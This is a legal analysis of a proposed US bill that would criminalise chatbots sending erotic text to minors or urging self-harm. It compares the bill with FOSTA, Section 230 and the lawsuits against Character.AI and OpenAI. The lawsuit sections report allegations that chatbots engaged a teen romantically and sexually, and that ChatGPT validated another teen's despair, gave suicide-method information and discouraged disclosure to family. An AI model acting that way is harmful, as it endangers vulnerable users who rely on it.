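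The bill does not authorize anyone, even the Attorney General, to seek an injunction over the crimes, and federal courts do not ordinarily issue injunctions against crimes unless a statute allows it. If a general-purpose assistant that is not a companion regularly urged teenagers to hurt themselves while displaying every notice that section 5 requires, the bill's only remedy would be a prosecution.

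Without the subpoena power in the introduced text, the Justice Department would often have to file a civil suit before it could force a provider to hand over its records. A grand jury can demand documents in a criminal investigation, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983) that the government's civil lawyers need a court order to get those documents.

Families would not receive the fines or penalties. Civil penalties generally go to the Treasury, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *S. 841* (2025), a cost estimate for a different bill. Criminal fines also count as federal revenue, according to the office's *S. 1829* (2025), which covers a bill on child sexual abuse material. Most criminal fines go into the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for compensation and support programs nationwide rather than for the victims in a particular case.

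Restitution is the only way a family might receive money under the bill. Under general sentencing law, a judge may order a defendant convicted of a title 18 crime to compensate victims for losses such as medical costs after a suicide attempt. Prosecutors can secure a conviction under section 91(c) without proving that a chatbot's words caused an injury, but for restitution they would have to show that the offense directly and proximately caused the harm.

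### A crime in the lowest class

Federal law classifies most crimes by the longest prison term a judge can impose. Under section 3559 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a crime with no prison term is an "infraction", the class below every felony and misdemeanor. Both offenses in section 91 would be infractions.

The default maximum fine for an infraction is $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for an organization (Berris and Bush, 2025, *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term*). Those limits would not cap the fine in section 91, because section 3571, the general law on fines, sets the maximum at the greatest of several amounts, including any amount named in the statute that creates the crime. A company could therefore be fined up to $250,000, which is 25 times the default maximum for an organization.

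The default maximum fine for an organization convicted of a felony is $500,000. Under the same rule, if Congress added a two-year prison term to section 91, the crimes would become felonies and the maximum fine for a company would double, even though a company can't be imprisoned.

An executive could not be sentenced to jail under section 91, because the section authorizes no prison term. Another provision of the U.S. Code lists a term of up to five days for an infraction, but section 3559(b) limits imprisonment to the term authorized by the statute describing the offense.

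A judge could also put a provider on probation for up to a year. As a condition of probation, the provider might have to repair the chatbot, test it regularly and report the results to the court. For a large company, probation could matter more than the fine, because the repairs might cost far more than $250,000 and the judge would supervise them.

The federal sentencing guidelines, which recommend fines for more serious crimes, do not apply to infractions, so the judge would rely on factors in the statutes. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024) lists several, including the defendant's income, earning capacity and financial resources, other people's losses from the offense, and the need to take away illegal gains. The judge also cannot set a fine so high that the defendant is unable to pay restitution to victims. The $250,000 fine is a maximum, and a small developer could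 expect to pay much less.

### Twice the gain or twice the loss

The maximum fine for a profitable product could also be much higher than $250,000. Section 3571(d) allows a fine of up to twice the gross gain anyone made from the offense or twice the gross loss it caused to someone other than the defendant, whichever is greater. This alternative fine would be available because Congress can exempt a crime from it only by referring specifically to section 3571, and the reported text does not.

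Suppose a companion app earns $6 million in subscriptions after its managers learn that it sends erotic text to minors and before they fix it. The crime is making the chatbot publicly available, so prosecutors could argue that the whole $6 million came from the offense and ask for a fine of up to twice that amount, $12 million. The provider would reply that only the money from minors counts, because most subscribers were adults who would have paid anyway. If 40 minors each paid $10 a month for six months, the gain was $2,400, and twice that is $4,800, far below $250,000.

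A limit based on loss could also exceed the stated maximum. If a family paid $200,000 for hospital treatment after a chatbot induced a suicide attempt, the limit would be $400,000. Grief and fear would not raise the limit, because the loss must be financial.

Under *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), prosecutors would have to prove these sums to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. In that case, a gas company had stored mercury without a permit, and the maximum fine was $50,000 for each day of the violation. The jury had not found how many days the violation lasted, and the Supreme Court held that a judge could not make that finding instead. In a section 91 case, prosecutors would need to allege the gain or loss in the charging document and ask the jury for a specific finding.

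A judge may also refuse to use section 3571(d) if the calculation would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing. A dispute over which of a million subscriptions resulted from a chatbot's erotic replies might well do so. The alternative fine seems most plausible for an app that sells sexual role-play to teenagers, because the gain and the crime are closely connected.

### What "per offense" counts

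The bill does not specify what counts as one offense, which lawyers call the unit of prosecution. If a chatbot engages 40 minors in forbidden conversations, the provider might have committed one crime by offering the chatbot, 40 crimes, one for each minor, or a separate crime in each conversation.

Congress can settle the question in a few words, as it did in the hazardous waste law in *Southern Union*, which set its fine by the day. Fair Observer's *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (2026) describes a California social media bill that would award $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages, whichever is greater. Section 91 has no comparable wording.

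When a criminal statute leaves the unit unclear, courts apply the rule of lenity and resolve serious doubts in the defendant's favor. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. United States* (1955). Bell had driven two women across a state line in one car and pleaded guilty to two counts under the Mann Act, which made it a crime to transport "any woman or girl" between states for prostitution. The trial judge gave him two consecutive sentences of two and a half years each.

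The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that Bell had committed one offense. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that Congress could have punished him separately for each woman, but found that the statute did not clearly do so. In such cases, Frankfurter wrote, "doubt will be resolved against turning a single transaction into multiple offenses". Justice Sherman Minton dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect each individual woman and could not have meant to make it easier to transport women "by the bus load".

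Prosecutors would make Minton's argument for counting each child. Congress wrote section 91 to protect children, and a provider that harms 40 of them has done more damage than one that harms a single child. Paragraph (B) of the sexual-content offense also uses the singular, "a minor". But Bell won even though the Mann Act used the singular too.

The case for counting each release is stronger. The act section 91 forbids is making a chatbot publicly available, which a company can do once for millions of people. Except in paragraph (B), the offenses refer to "minors" in the plural, which suggests that one crime can involve several of them. Under *Bell*, a court still in doubt would have to choose this reading over one that multiplied the fine.

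Counting each conversation separately is the least likely reading, because a conversation is something the chatbot does after the provider has made the chatbot available. The Mann Act raised a similar question when a man repeatedly induced the same woman to travel for prostitution. An opinion published with the U.S. Supreme Court's order in *McCray v. U.S.* (1972) discussed whether each inducement was a separate crime, but the Court did not decide the point.

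Even if offenses are counted by release, the number could be disputed. A provider that updates its model every month might have released one chatbot or twelve in a year. A single chatbot could violate both the sexual-content and the self-harm provisions, which would probably count as two offenses. A provider that paid its fine but left the chatbot unchanged could probably face a second charge, because it would be making the chatbot available again after the first conviction.

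The civil penalties also leave unclear how to count violations, because Section 7 says, circularly, that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation". The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Bittner v. United States* (2023), described in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties* (2023). Alexandru Bittner had filed five annual reports of his foreign bank accounts late. The tax authorities counted 272 unreported accounts and demanded $2.72 million. The Court held, 5–4, that each late report was one violation, which reduced the maximum to $50,000. Justice Neil Gorsuch also relied on the rule of lenity, but only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined that part of his opinion, so the rule may carry less weight in civil cases.

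The majority in *Bittner* based its result on what the law required people to do, which was to file a report. Applying that method to section 5 might produce very large penalties. The duty to freeze existing companion accounts applies to "each user account", and the duty to identify the chatbot as an AI system arises at the start of "each conversation". If a faulty update removed the notice from 1,000 conversations, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $250 million. A provider could answer that the section addresses "each artificial intelligence chatbot", so one faulty chatbot is one violation. Still, the text of section 5 supports counting by conversation better than the text of section 91 does, so the civil penalties for a missing notice could in theory exceed the criminal fine.

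### Forty minors under three readings

The table shows the maximum criminal fine if 40 minors each have 25 forbidden conversations with one chatbot. It assumes a large provider with annual revenue of $350 billion and a two-person developer with annual revenue of $200,000, and leaves out any fine based on gain or loss.

| What counts as one offense | Offenses | Maximum fine | Time for the large provider to earn it | Time for the two-person developer to earn it |
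|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each release | 1 | $250,000 | 23 seconds | 15 months |
| Each child | 40 | $10 million | 15 minutes | 50 years |
| Each conversation | 1,000 | $250 million | 6 hours 15 minutes | 1,250 years |

Both providers would need longer to pay from profit than from revenue. A court probably wouldn't collect the largest sums from the small developer, because the judge must consider ability to pay and the Eighth Amendment forbids fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offense. But if courts count offenses by release, as *Bell* suggests they would, the number of children affects only how severe a sentence the judge chooses below the $250,000 limit.

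### Is the fine too small for large providers?

Advocates of tougher penalties argue that fixed penalties do not deter the largest technology companies. The Digital Citizens Alliance's *As tech giants weigh AI decisions that could harm users* compares a $500 million penalty for Google to a $71 speeding ticket for someone who earns $50,000 a year. The comparison implies annual revenue of about $350 billion for Google, the figure used in the table. On the same scale, a $250,000 fine would cost the driver less than four cents. The group wants fines set as a percentage of worldwide revenue, rising with repeated violations, and would make companies forfeit their profits from any period in which they knowingly broke the rules.

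The opinion article in Fair Observer also calls big technology companies "unbothered by most penalties" and points to much larger sums in civil cases. After a New Mexico jury found against Meta in March 2026, the company faced $375 million in fines, and in August the judge added $567 million in remedies. The total is nearly 3,800 times the maximum fine for one offense under section 91.

The best reply is that a conviction would hurt a company in ways beyond the fine. Investors and business customers would learn that a jury had found the company knew its chatbot was harming children or consciously disregarded that fact. Federal agencies can exclude companies from government contracts for conduct that shows a lack of business integrity. Families suing over the same product might persuade a court to treat the jury's findings as settled. A $250,000 fine would also be significant for a convicted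 executive, unless the employer paid it.

This is a good reply, but the way the bill is written weakens it. A company could truthfully describe its conviction as an infraction, the lowest class of federal crime. Some courts hesitate to treat a conviction for a minor offense as conclusive in a later lawsuit, because defendants do not always have reason to contest such charges fully. Prosecutors with limited staff may also prefer cases that can end in prison. The threat of a fine of twice the gain from the offense, or of a year of court supervision, would probably deter the largest providers more than the $250,000 fine.

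### Would small developers shut minors out?

EFF makes nearly the opposite criticism, that penalties this large would lead small developers to block young users or avoid building some tools. For the two-person developer in the table, even one maximum fine is more than a year's revenue. Defending a federal case could cost about as much, and the developer would have to pay its lawyers even if acquitted.

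The most obvious reply is that the mental-state requirement protects a developer that makes an honest mistake, and a developer that can't afford a large fine can ask the judge for a small one. The bill also explicitly requires shutting minors out of AI companions, so for those products EFF disagrees with the ban rather than the size of the fine.

That requirement helps small developers of other chatbots less than it first appears to, because it protects them only from the criminal charge. They might block teenagers even though the bill allows teenagers to use their chatbots. EFF gives the example of a customer service chatbot that responds with empathy when it recognizes a user's frustration, which might make it a companion under the bill's definition. If the chatbot can discuss too many topics to qualify for the exclusion for narrow tools, its developer could owe civil penalties for failing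 to check ages, even after deciding in good faith that the check was unnecessary.

Blocking minors may not be cheap either. An "adults only" rule that teenagers ignore would not protect a developer, so the developer would have to check every user's age, including adults who only want help with a spreadsheet. Some small developers would buy age checks from an outside firm. Others might remove the features that worry them, so adults would lose those features too.

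## The 2018 sex-trafficking law as a precedent for prosecuting online services

An earlier law offers some evidence on whether prosecutors would use section 91 and whether companies would react as EFF predicts. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law on 11 April 2018, made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Like section 91, it targets a service's operator rather than its users.

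### What section 2421A forbids

Section 2421A of title 18 makes it a crime to own, manage or operate an "interactive computer service" with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution (Judge Patricia Millett, quoting the statute in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America*, 2023). Interactive computer services include websites and search engines. The basic offense carries a maximum prison term of 10 years.

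The aggravated offense carries up to 25 years in prison. It requires the same intent, and the defendant must also have either promoted or facilitated the prostitution of at least five people or recklessly disregarded the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Sex trafficking means commercial sex that involves a minor, or an adult subjected to force, fraud or coercion.

Both FOSTA and the GUARD Act use the phrase "reckless disregard", but in FOSTA recklessness only lengthens the possible sentence of someone who intended to promote prostitution, while under section 91 of the GUARD Act recklessness is enough for guilt. A dating site owner who suspects that pimps use the site, would prefer that they left, and does little about them has not violated FOSTA's section 2421A, because the owner does not intend to promote prostitution. A chatbot provider with the same attitude to erotic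 conversations with minors could be guilty under section 91(b).

| | Section 2421A (FOSTA) | Section 91 (reported text) |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's act | Owning, managing or operating an interactive computer service | Making a chatbot publicly available |
| Minimum mental state | Intent to promote or facilitate prostitution | Reckless disregard of what the chatbot does |
| Link to interstate commerce | Required | Not required |
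| Attempts | Covered | Not covered |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years, or 25 if aggravated | None |
| Maximum fine, before any increase for gain or loss | $250,000 for an individual, $500,000 for an organization | $250,000 per offense for either |
| Restitution | Mandatory for reckless disregard of trafficking | At the judge's discretion |
| Victims' right to sue | Yes, for the aggravated offense | No |

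FOSTA also has a defense for services aimed at places where prostitution is legal, such as parts of Nevada. The defendant must prove that promoting or facilitating prostitution is lawful there, according to the statute's text in FindLaw's *Promotion or facilitation of prostitution and reckless disregard of sex trafficking*. The defense does not apply to the trafficking form of the aggravated offense. Section 91 has no defenses of its own.

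### How often prosecutors have used it

Prosecutors in Oklahoma brought the first charge in June 2019, in *United States v. Palms*. They alleged only the basic offense, and the judge acquitted the defendant of it without sending the count to the jury.

The government had more success with its next case, in which it charged Wilhan Martono in June 2020. Martono had created and run CityXGuide, a leading site for prostitution advertisements. The Justice Department's *US v. Wilhan Martono (CityXGuide)* describes a 28-count indictment that included racketeering and money laundering charges. In August 2021, Martono pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating section 2421A. According to the Secret Service (2022), this was the first guilty plea under FOSTA. A judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $15 million in assets.

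FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to report on the law's results. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) identified at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 through 2020 against people who controlled online prostitution platforms. Only the case against Martono included an aggravated FOSTA charge. GAO left *Palms* out of the count because it involved only the basic offense.

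Justice Department officials told GAO the number was low because FOSTA was new and could not apply to earlier conduct, and because prosecutors had already succeeded with racketeering and money laundering charges. They had used those older laws against Backpage, the largest site for prostitution advertisements, which federal authorities seized five days before FOSTA became law. In 2024 a judge sentenced one of its owners, Michael Lacey, to five years in prison and another, Scott Spear, to ten, according to the Justice Department's *Three Owners of Notorious Prostitution Website Backpage Sentenced*.

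The officials still saw uses for FOSTA. Its maximum sentence is 25 years, compared with the usual 5, 10 or 20 under the older laws, and an extra charge gives prosecutors another chance at a conviction if another charge fails. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible for the report, said in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that the law had not led to many prosecutions, but that after three years it might be too soon to call it useless.

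Four years later, Lane and Olanrewaju (2025), in *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law*, wrote that nothing appeared to have changed since GAO's report. Their report for the advocacy group Fight for the Future omits Martono's conviction but identifies no others. These accounts could have missed a little-noticed case, so they are better evidence that prosecutors rarely use section 2421A than of an exact total.

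GAO also found only one private lawsuit seeking damages under the new section. The plaintiff asked for $26 million under several laws, and a court dismissed the case in March 2021.

Prosecutors may have more use for section 91 than for FOSTA. Older felonies covered much the same conduct as FOSTA, but no federal crime clearly covers a company whose chatbot sends minors explicit text that is not obscene, or urges them to commit suicide. Recklessness should also be easier to prove than intent. Justice Department officials told GAO that proving intent could require searching huge volumes of messages and financial records. But where an older crime does fit, prosecutors would have even more reason to prefer it than they had with FOSTA, because section 91 carries no prison term.

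### How online services reacted

Craigslist, the classified advertising site, removed all its personal ads two days after Congress passed FOSTA, before the president had signed it. The company cited the law as its reason and removed even the ads in nonsexual categories. Reddit began deleting content, and Google removed adult material from Google Drive accounts, according to Lane and Olanrewaju.

Craigslist also closed its therapeutic services section, and Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, alleged that he lost a substantial number of clients as a result. An organization that worked with sex workers abandoned a planned tool for reporting violent clients, although such a tool, like a massage business, was not an obvious target of a law against sex trafficking.

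GAO concluded that it could not separate FOSTA's effects on the online sex trade from those of the Backpage seizure, because the two came within five days of each other. Craigslist's personals closed about two weeks before the seizure, so the seizure could not have caused that closure.

Sex workers have also reported harm in surveys. In a 2022 survey by the sex workers' rights group COYOTE RI, 78 percent of respondents said FOSTA had made it harder to screen clients. A letter from Senator Warren's office cites a 2024 survey of 440 sex workers in which almost 80 percent said they had lost online accounts. These figures are self-reported and don't establish how much of the harm FOSTA caused.

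Unlike Craigslist, many sites that depended on prostitution moved their servers and domain registrations abroad after April 2018, mainly to Europe. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau had become much less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators since the Backpage seizure. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but foreign sites might ignore them, and requests through foreign governments could take months or years.

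The law review article *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concluded that the law's policy outcomes had been far greater than its legal effects. The Craigslist example supports that conclusion. A company can respond to the possibility of prosecution long before it knows how prosecutors or judges will interpret a criminal law.

The record is less useful for predicting which response chatbot companies would choose. Craigslist could remove a free section and keep the rest of its business. A chatbot provider has no such section to close, because the same model writes erotic stories and helps with algebra. The provider might exclude minors, restrict sexual conversations for everyone, or keep the product as it is and improve its safeguards. A large provider that wants teenage users would have more reason to pay for safeguards than a small one that earns little from them.

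Under the 2018 law, Craigslist's managers faced possible long prison terms and lawsuits by victims. Section 91 creates neither, but its mental-state requirement is lower, so a provider can break the law without wanting anything illegal to happen.

### *Woodhull* and the meaning of "facilitate"

Koszyk, the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and Alex Andrews challenged FOSTA in June 2018. Andrews had created Rate That Rescue, a website where sex workers warn one another about violence and share information about services such as payment processors. The challengers argued that the law's phrase "promote or facilitate" was broad enough to criminalize giving safety advice or arguing for legalization.

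FOSTA's challengers had some reason to fear a broad reading of the law. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., acknowledged that "facilitate" could mean making prostitution easier in any way, and allowed their case to proceed. In 2023 the court upheld FOSTA by reading it more narrowly, holding that the law requires an intent to aid or abet the prostitution of another person.

She based that reading on the surrounding words as well as the verbs. "Promoting prostitution" already had a specialized meaning in criminal law, which includes recruiting prostitutes and finding customers for them. Two weeks earlier, in *Hansen*, the Supreme Court had treated facilitation as another name for aiding and abetting. The phrase "the prostitution of another person" also suggested helping with a particular person's prostitution, not discussing the subject. Finally, she applied the rule that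 courts should choose a reasonable interpretation that avoids serious constitutional problems.

Under the decision, FOSTA does not cover general advocacy, safety advice to sex workers or the preservation of old web pages. EFF, whose lawyers helped represent the challengers, said the decision sharply narrowed the law but left uncertainty for online intermediaries. The decision came more than five years after Craigslist removed its personal ads.

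The challengers separately argued that "reckless disregard" was unconstitutionally vague because FOSTA did not define it. Millett rejected the argument because the phrase has a settled meaning in criminal law. A provider that challenged the same phrase in section 91 would probably lose too. A challenge to "erotically" would have a better chance because that word has no comparable history in criminal law.

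The rest of *Woodhull* is harder to apply to the GUARD Act, because aiding and abetting requires that someone else commit a crime. A teenager who exchanges erotic messages with software or attempts suicide has usually not committed one. Only the parts of section 91(c) about violence and homicide involve a crime by the user. A judge who wanted to narrow the other provisions would need a different limit.

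### Hosting posts and generating replies

In the typical FOSTA case, a user writes an advertisement and the defendant runs the site that displays it. The company's culpability depends on what it intends to do with other people's material. Under section 91, the defendant's own product produces the material.

One of the main objections to holding online services responsible is weaker for chatbot providers. A site with millions of users cannot know what each will post, and it may have to delete lawful posts to catch illegal ones. A chatbot provider cannot predict every reply either, but it chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and can filter a reply before the user sees it. Safety instructions prevented most of the romantic and sexual failures in the tests by Mock and colleagues, whereas Craigslist had no comparable way to change what its users wrote.

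The division is less clear in practice because some companion services let users create characters and publish them for others. If one user writes a character who makes explicit sexual advances, and the model then plays that character with a 14-year-old, both the user and the company have contributed to the text, a shared responsibility that matters most under Section 230.

### Section 230 and federal crimes

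Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a customer posts a false accusation against a plumber on a review site, the plumber can generally sue the customer but not the site.

Section 230(e)(1) exempts from the protection the enforcement of federal laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children, and of "any other Federal criminal statute". The U.S. Senate bill would put section 91 in title 18, so the exception would cover it without any amendment to Section 230. Millett reasoned that the exception applies automatically to new federal crimes, though the challengers in *Woodhull* had not argued otherwise. A provider charged under section 91 therefore could not use Section 230 to block the prosecution, even if a court decided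 that a user had supplied every word.

Congress needed to amend Section 230 in FOSTA to allow some civil claims over sex trafficking and to allow state prosecutions for conduct that violates the federal laws on trafficking or section 2421A. Survivors of trafficking had sued Backpage and lost because the advertisements came from users. In *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Backpage.com* (2016), the federal appeals court in Boston held that Section 230's exception for criminal law did not extend to private lawsuits, even those based on a criminal statute.

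The GUARD Act contains no similar amendment to Section 230, whereas the pending STOP CSAM Act would create an exception for some civil claims over child sexual abuse material. Families and state prosecutors using other laws against a chatbot provider would still have to overcome any Section 230 defense. Section 230 should be less of an obstacle to the GUARD Act's civil penalties, although its criminal-law exception does not cover them. Those penalties punish a provider for failing to check ages or display notices, which does not treat it as the publisher of someone else's words.

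### Does someone else provide a chatbot's words?

The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so the same content can have several providers. If the company behind a chatbot is one of them, it loses the protection for that content, even if the user and the people who wrote the training data also contributed.

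The strongest argument against immunity rests on that definition. A chatbot generates a new reply to each user's message, using a system the company designed. During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. His remark is not binding, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

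Defenders of immunity compare chatbots to search engines. Courts have protected search companies when they automatically extract and display passages from other websites, and a language model also derives its output from text that other people wrote, including the user's prompt. On this view, the company provides a neutral tool, and a person who asks for an erotic story is responsible for the result.

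In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match people with housing. Under this test, a chatbot that reproduces a passage from a web page has a plausible claim to protection, but one that answers a despairing teenager by urging suicide has a weaker claim because it added the harmful part itself.

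By early 2026 no federal appeals court had decided whether Section 230 protects text that a chatbot composes. The issue was not raised in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about ChatGPT falsely linking a radio host to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on the basis of defamation law. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, but OpenAI listed the law among its defenses to the Raine family's suit in November 2025.

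Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 with Chris Cox, has said that it does not protect what chatbots generate. He repeated this in January 2026, during the controversy over sexualized images made by xAI's Grok. His statements are useful evidence of how he reads the law now, but judges will give more weight to the text Congress enacted in 1996, when it was considering message boards.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried to settle the question in June 2023 with a bill that would have removed Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Cruz objected. The GUARD Act does not settle the question either. Its definition of a chatbot includes any qualifying "interactive computer service", a term also used in Section 230, but the term helps determine who can claim the protection, not whose words the chatbot produced.

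## The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Since October 2024, families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI without waiting for Congress to decide how Section 230 applies to chatbots. The suits rely on tort law, the mostly state-made law that lets people recover money from those who wrongfully harmed them. Many of the suits concern the harms that section 91 addresses, but a family can win without proving a crime.

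### Negligence and strict product liability

To win a negligence case, a family must prove that the company owed the child a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this failure caused an injury. A company can be negligent even if nobody there considered what its chatbot might tell a 13-year-old.

Under strict product liability, the family must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court recognized two ways to prove a defective design. The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A product can also be defective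 because it lacks a warning about a danger that its manufacturer knew of or could have discovered.

These rules apply to products but generally not to services, so chatbot companies have good reason to call their chatbots services. If a court agreed, a family could still sue for negligence.

In either kind of case, the family only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. Punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, require clear and convincing evidence in Florida and California. Ordinary damages can include a family's financial losses and the loss of a child's companionship. Florida also compensates parents for their mental suffering when a minor child dies, but California does not compensate them for grief.

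### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had employed them before they started the company and rehired them in 2024. The court's *Order* (2025) summarizes her allegations. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and its listing described it as suitable for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became dependent on the app and withdrew from his family. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. Sewell died in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

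Garcia's claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim, so her May 2025 order did not establish what had happened or why Sewell died. Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and Garcia was not present during the conversations.

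The more important question was whether the app was a product. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, including in cases that blamed video games for killings. Conway let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Garcia had alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let users exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms.

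That distinction may be hard to apply at trial, because a chatbot's design largely determines what it writes. It also marks a difference from section 91, which makes the prohibited content an element of the crime. A provider with thorough age checks could still commit the crime if it knew that some minors got past them and received erotic text.

The defendants argued that the negligence claim failed because they had no duty to prevent Sewell's suicide. Florida law normally imposes such a duty only on someone who has taken custody of the person, such as a hospital. Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care on another basis, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

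Garcia alleged that Google had helped Character Technologies commit its wrongs by supplying technology and specialized computing services. Under Florida law, that claim requires actual knowledge, not just recklessness. Conway found the allegations of knowledge sufficient because they described internal Google research into the dangers of the underlying technology. On this claim, Garcia would have had to prove a more culpable mental state than a prosecutor would under section 91, though by a lower standard of proof.

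The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the entire suit because users have a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model are expressive. She did not rule that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment. The digital rights groups CDT and EFF supported an immediate appeal on the question in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), but the parties settled before an appeals court decided it.

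The settlement became public in January 2026. ABC 17 News reported that it included Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements. No jury considered whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Sewell's death.

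### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. According to the complaint, the chatbot validated his despair, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of his distress.

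The complaint also alleges that in May 2024, five days before launching the model Adam used, OpenAI stopped telling ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead told it to continue such conversations without encouraging or enabling self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI then removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025 and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

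The Raines claim strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and a violation of California's unfair competition law. They also bring a survival action, which lets an estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought. California allows punitive damages in a survival action but generally not for wrongful death. The family also asks the court to order safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

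OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* describes the company as doubting that "any 'cause' can be attributed to" the death. OpenAI said that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Those facts, if proved, would matter but would not necessarily defeat the claim. In California, a cause must be a substantial factor in the harm, and a harm can have more than one cause. A person's own decision to commit suicide can break the chain of causation, much as the trial judge in *Carter* reasoned about the texts Carter sent before Roy's final attempt. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant could still be liable if its conduct caused a mental illness that produced an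 uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The Raines' lawyers would therefore need evidence of how the chatbot affected Adam's state of mind, probably from psychiatrists as well as the chat logs.

OpenAI's other main defense is that Adam misused ChatGPT. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI blamed the harm at least partly on Adam's use of the chatbot in ways the company had not authorized, intended or been able to foresee. OpenAI also cited terms that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

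OpenAI's terms of use are weak evidence that the teenager's use was unforeseeable, because a company has little reason to prohibit something it has never imagined anyone doing. The terms might still reduce the damages, since California juries can divide responsibility between a manufacturer and a careless user, even in a strict liability case. But juries judge a minor by what can reasonably be expected of someone of the same age and experience, and OpenAI would have to persuade them to blame a suicidal 16-year-old for breaking the terms.

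In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined 12 suits against OpenAI from several California counties, including *Raine*, for joint management. OpenAI supported the combination, while the Raines opposed it. The order also stayed every case until the court system assigned a judge to handle them.

By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Conway's ruling on that question for Character.AI was only preliminary, was made under Florida law, and does not bind a California judge.

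### Later suits by families and states

Most of the early California suits concern adults, whom section 91 would not protect. Only two of the eight cases originally proposed for consolidation involved minors, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A later suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death in philosophical conversations and did not end them after he expressed suicidal thoughts.

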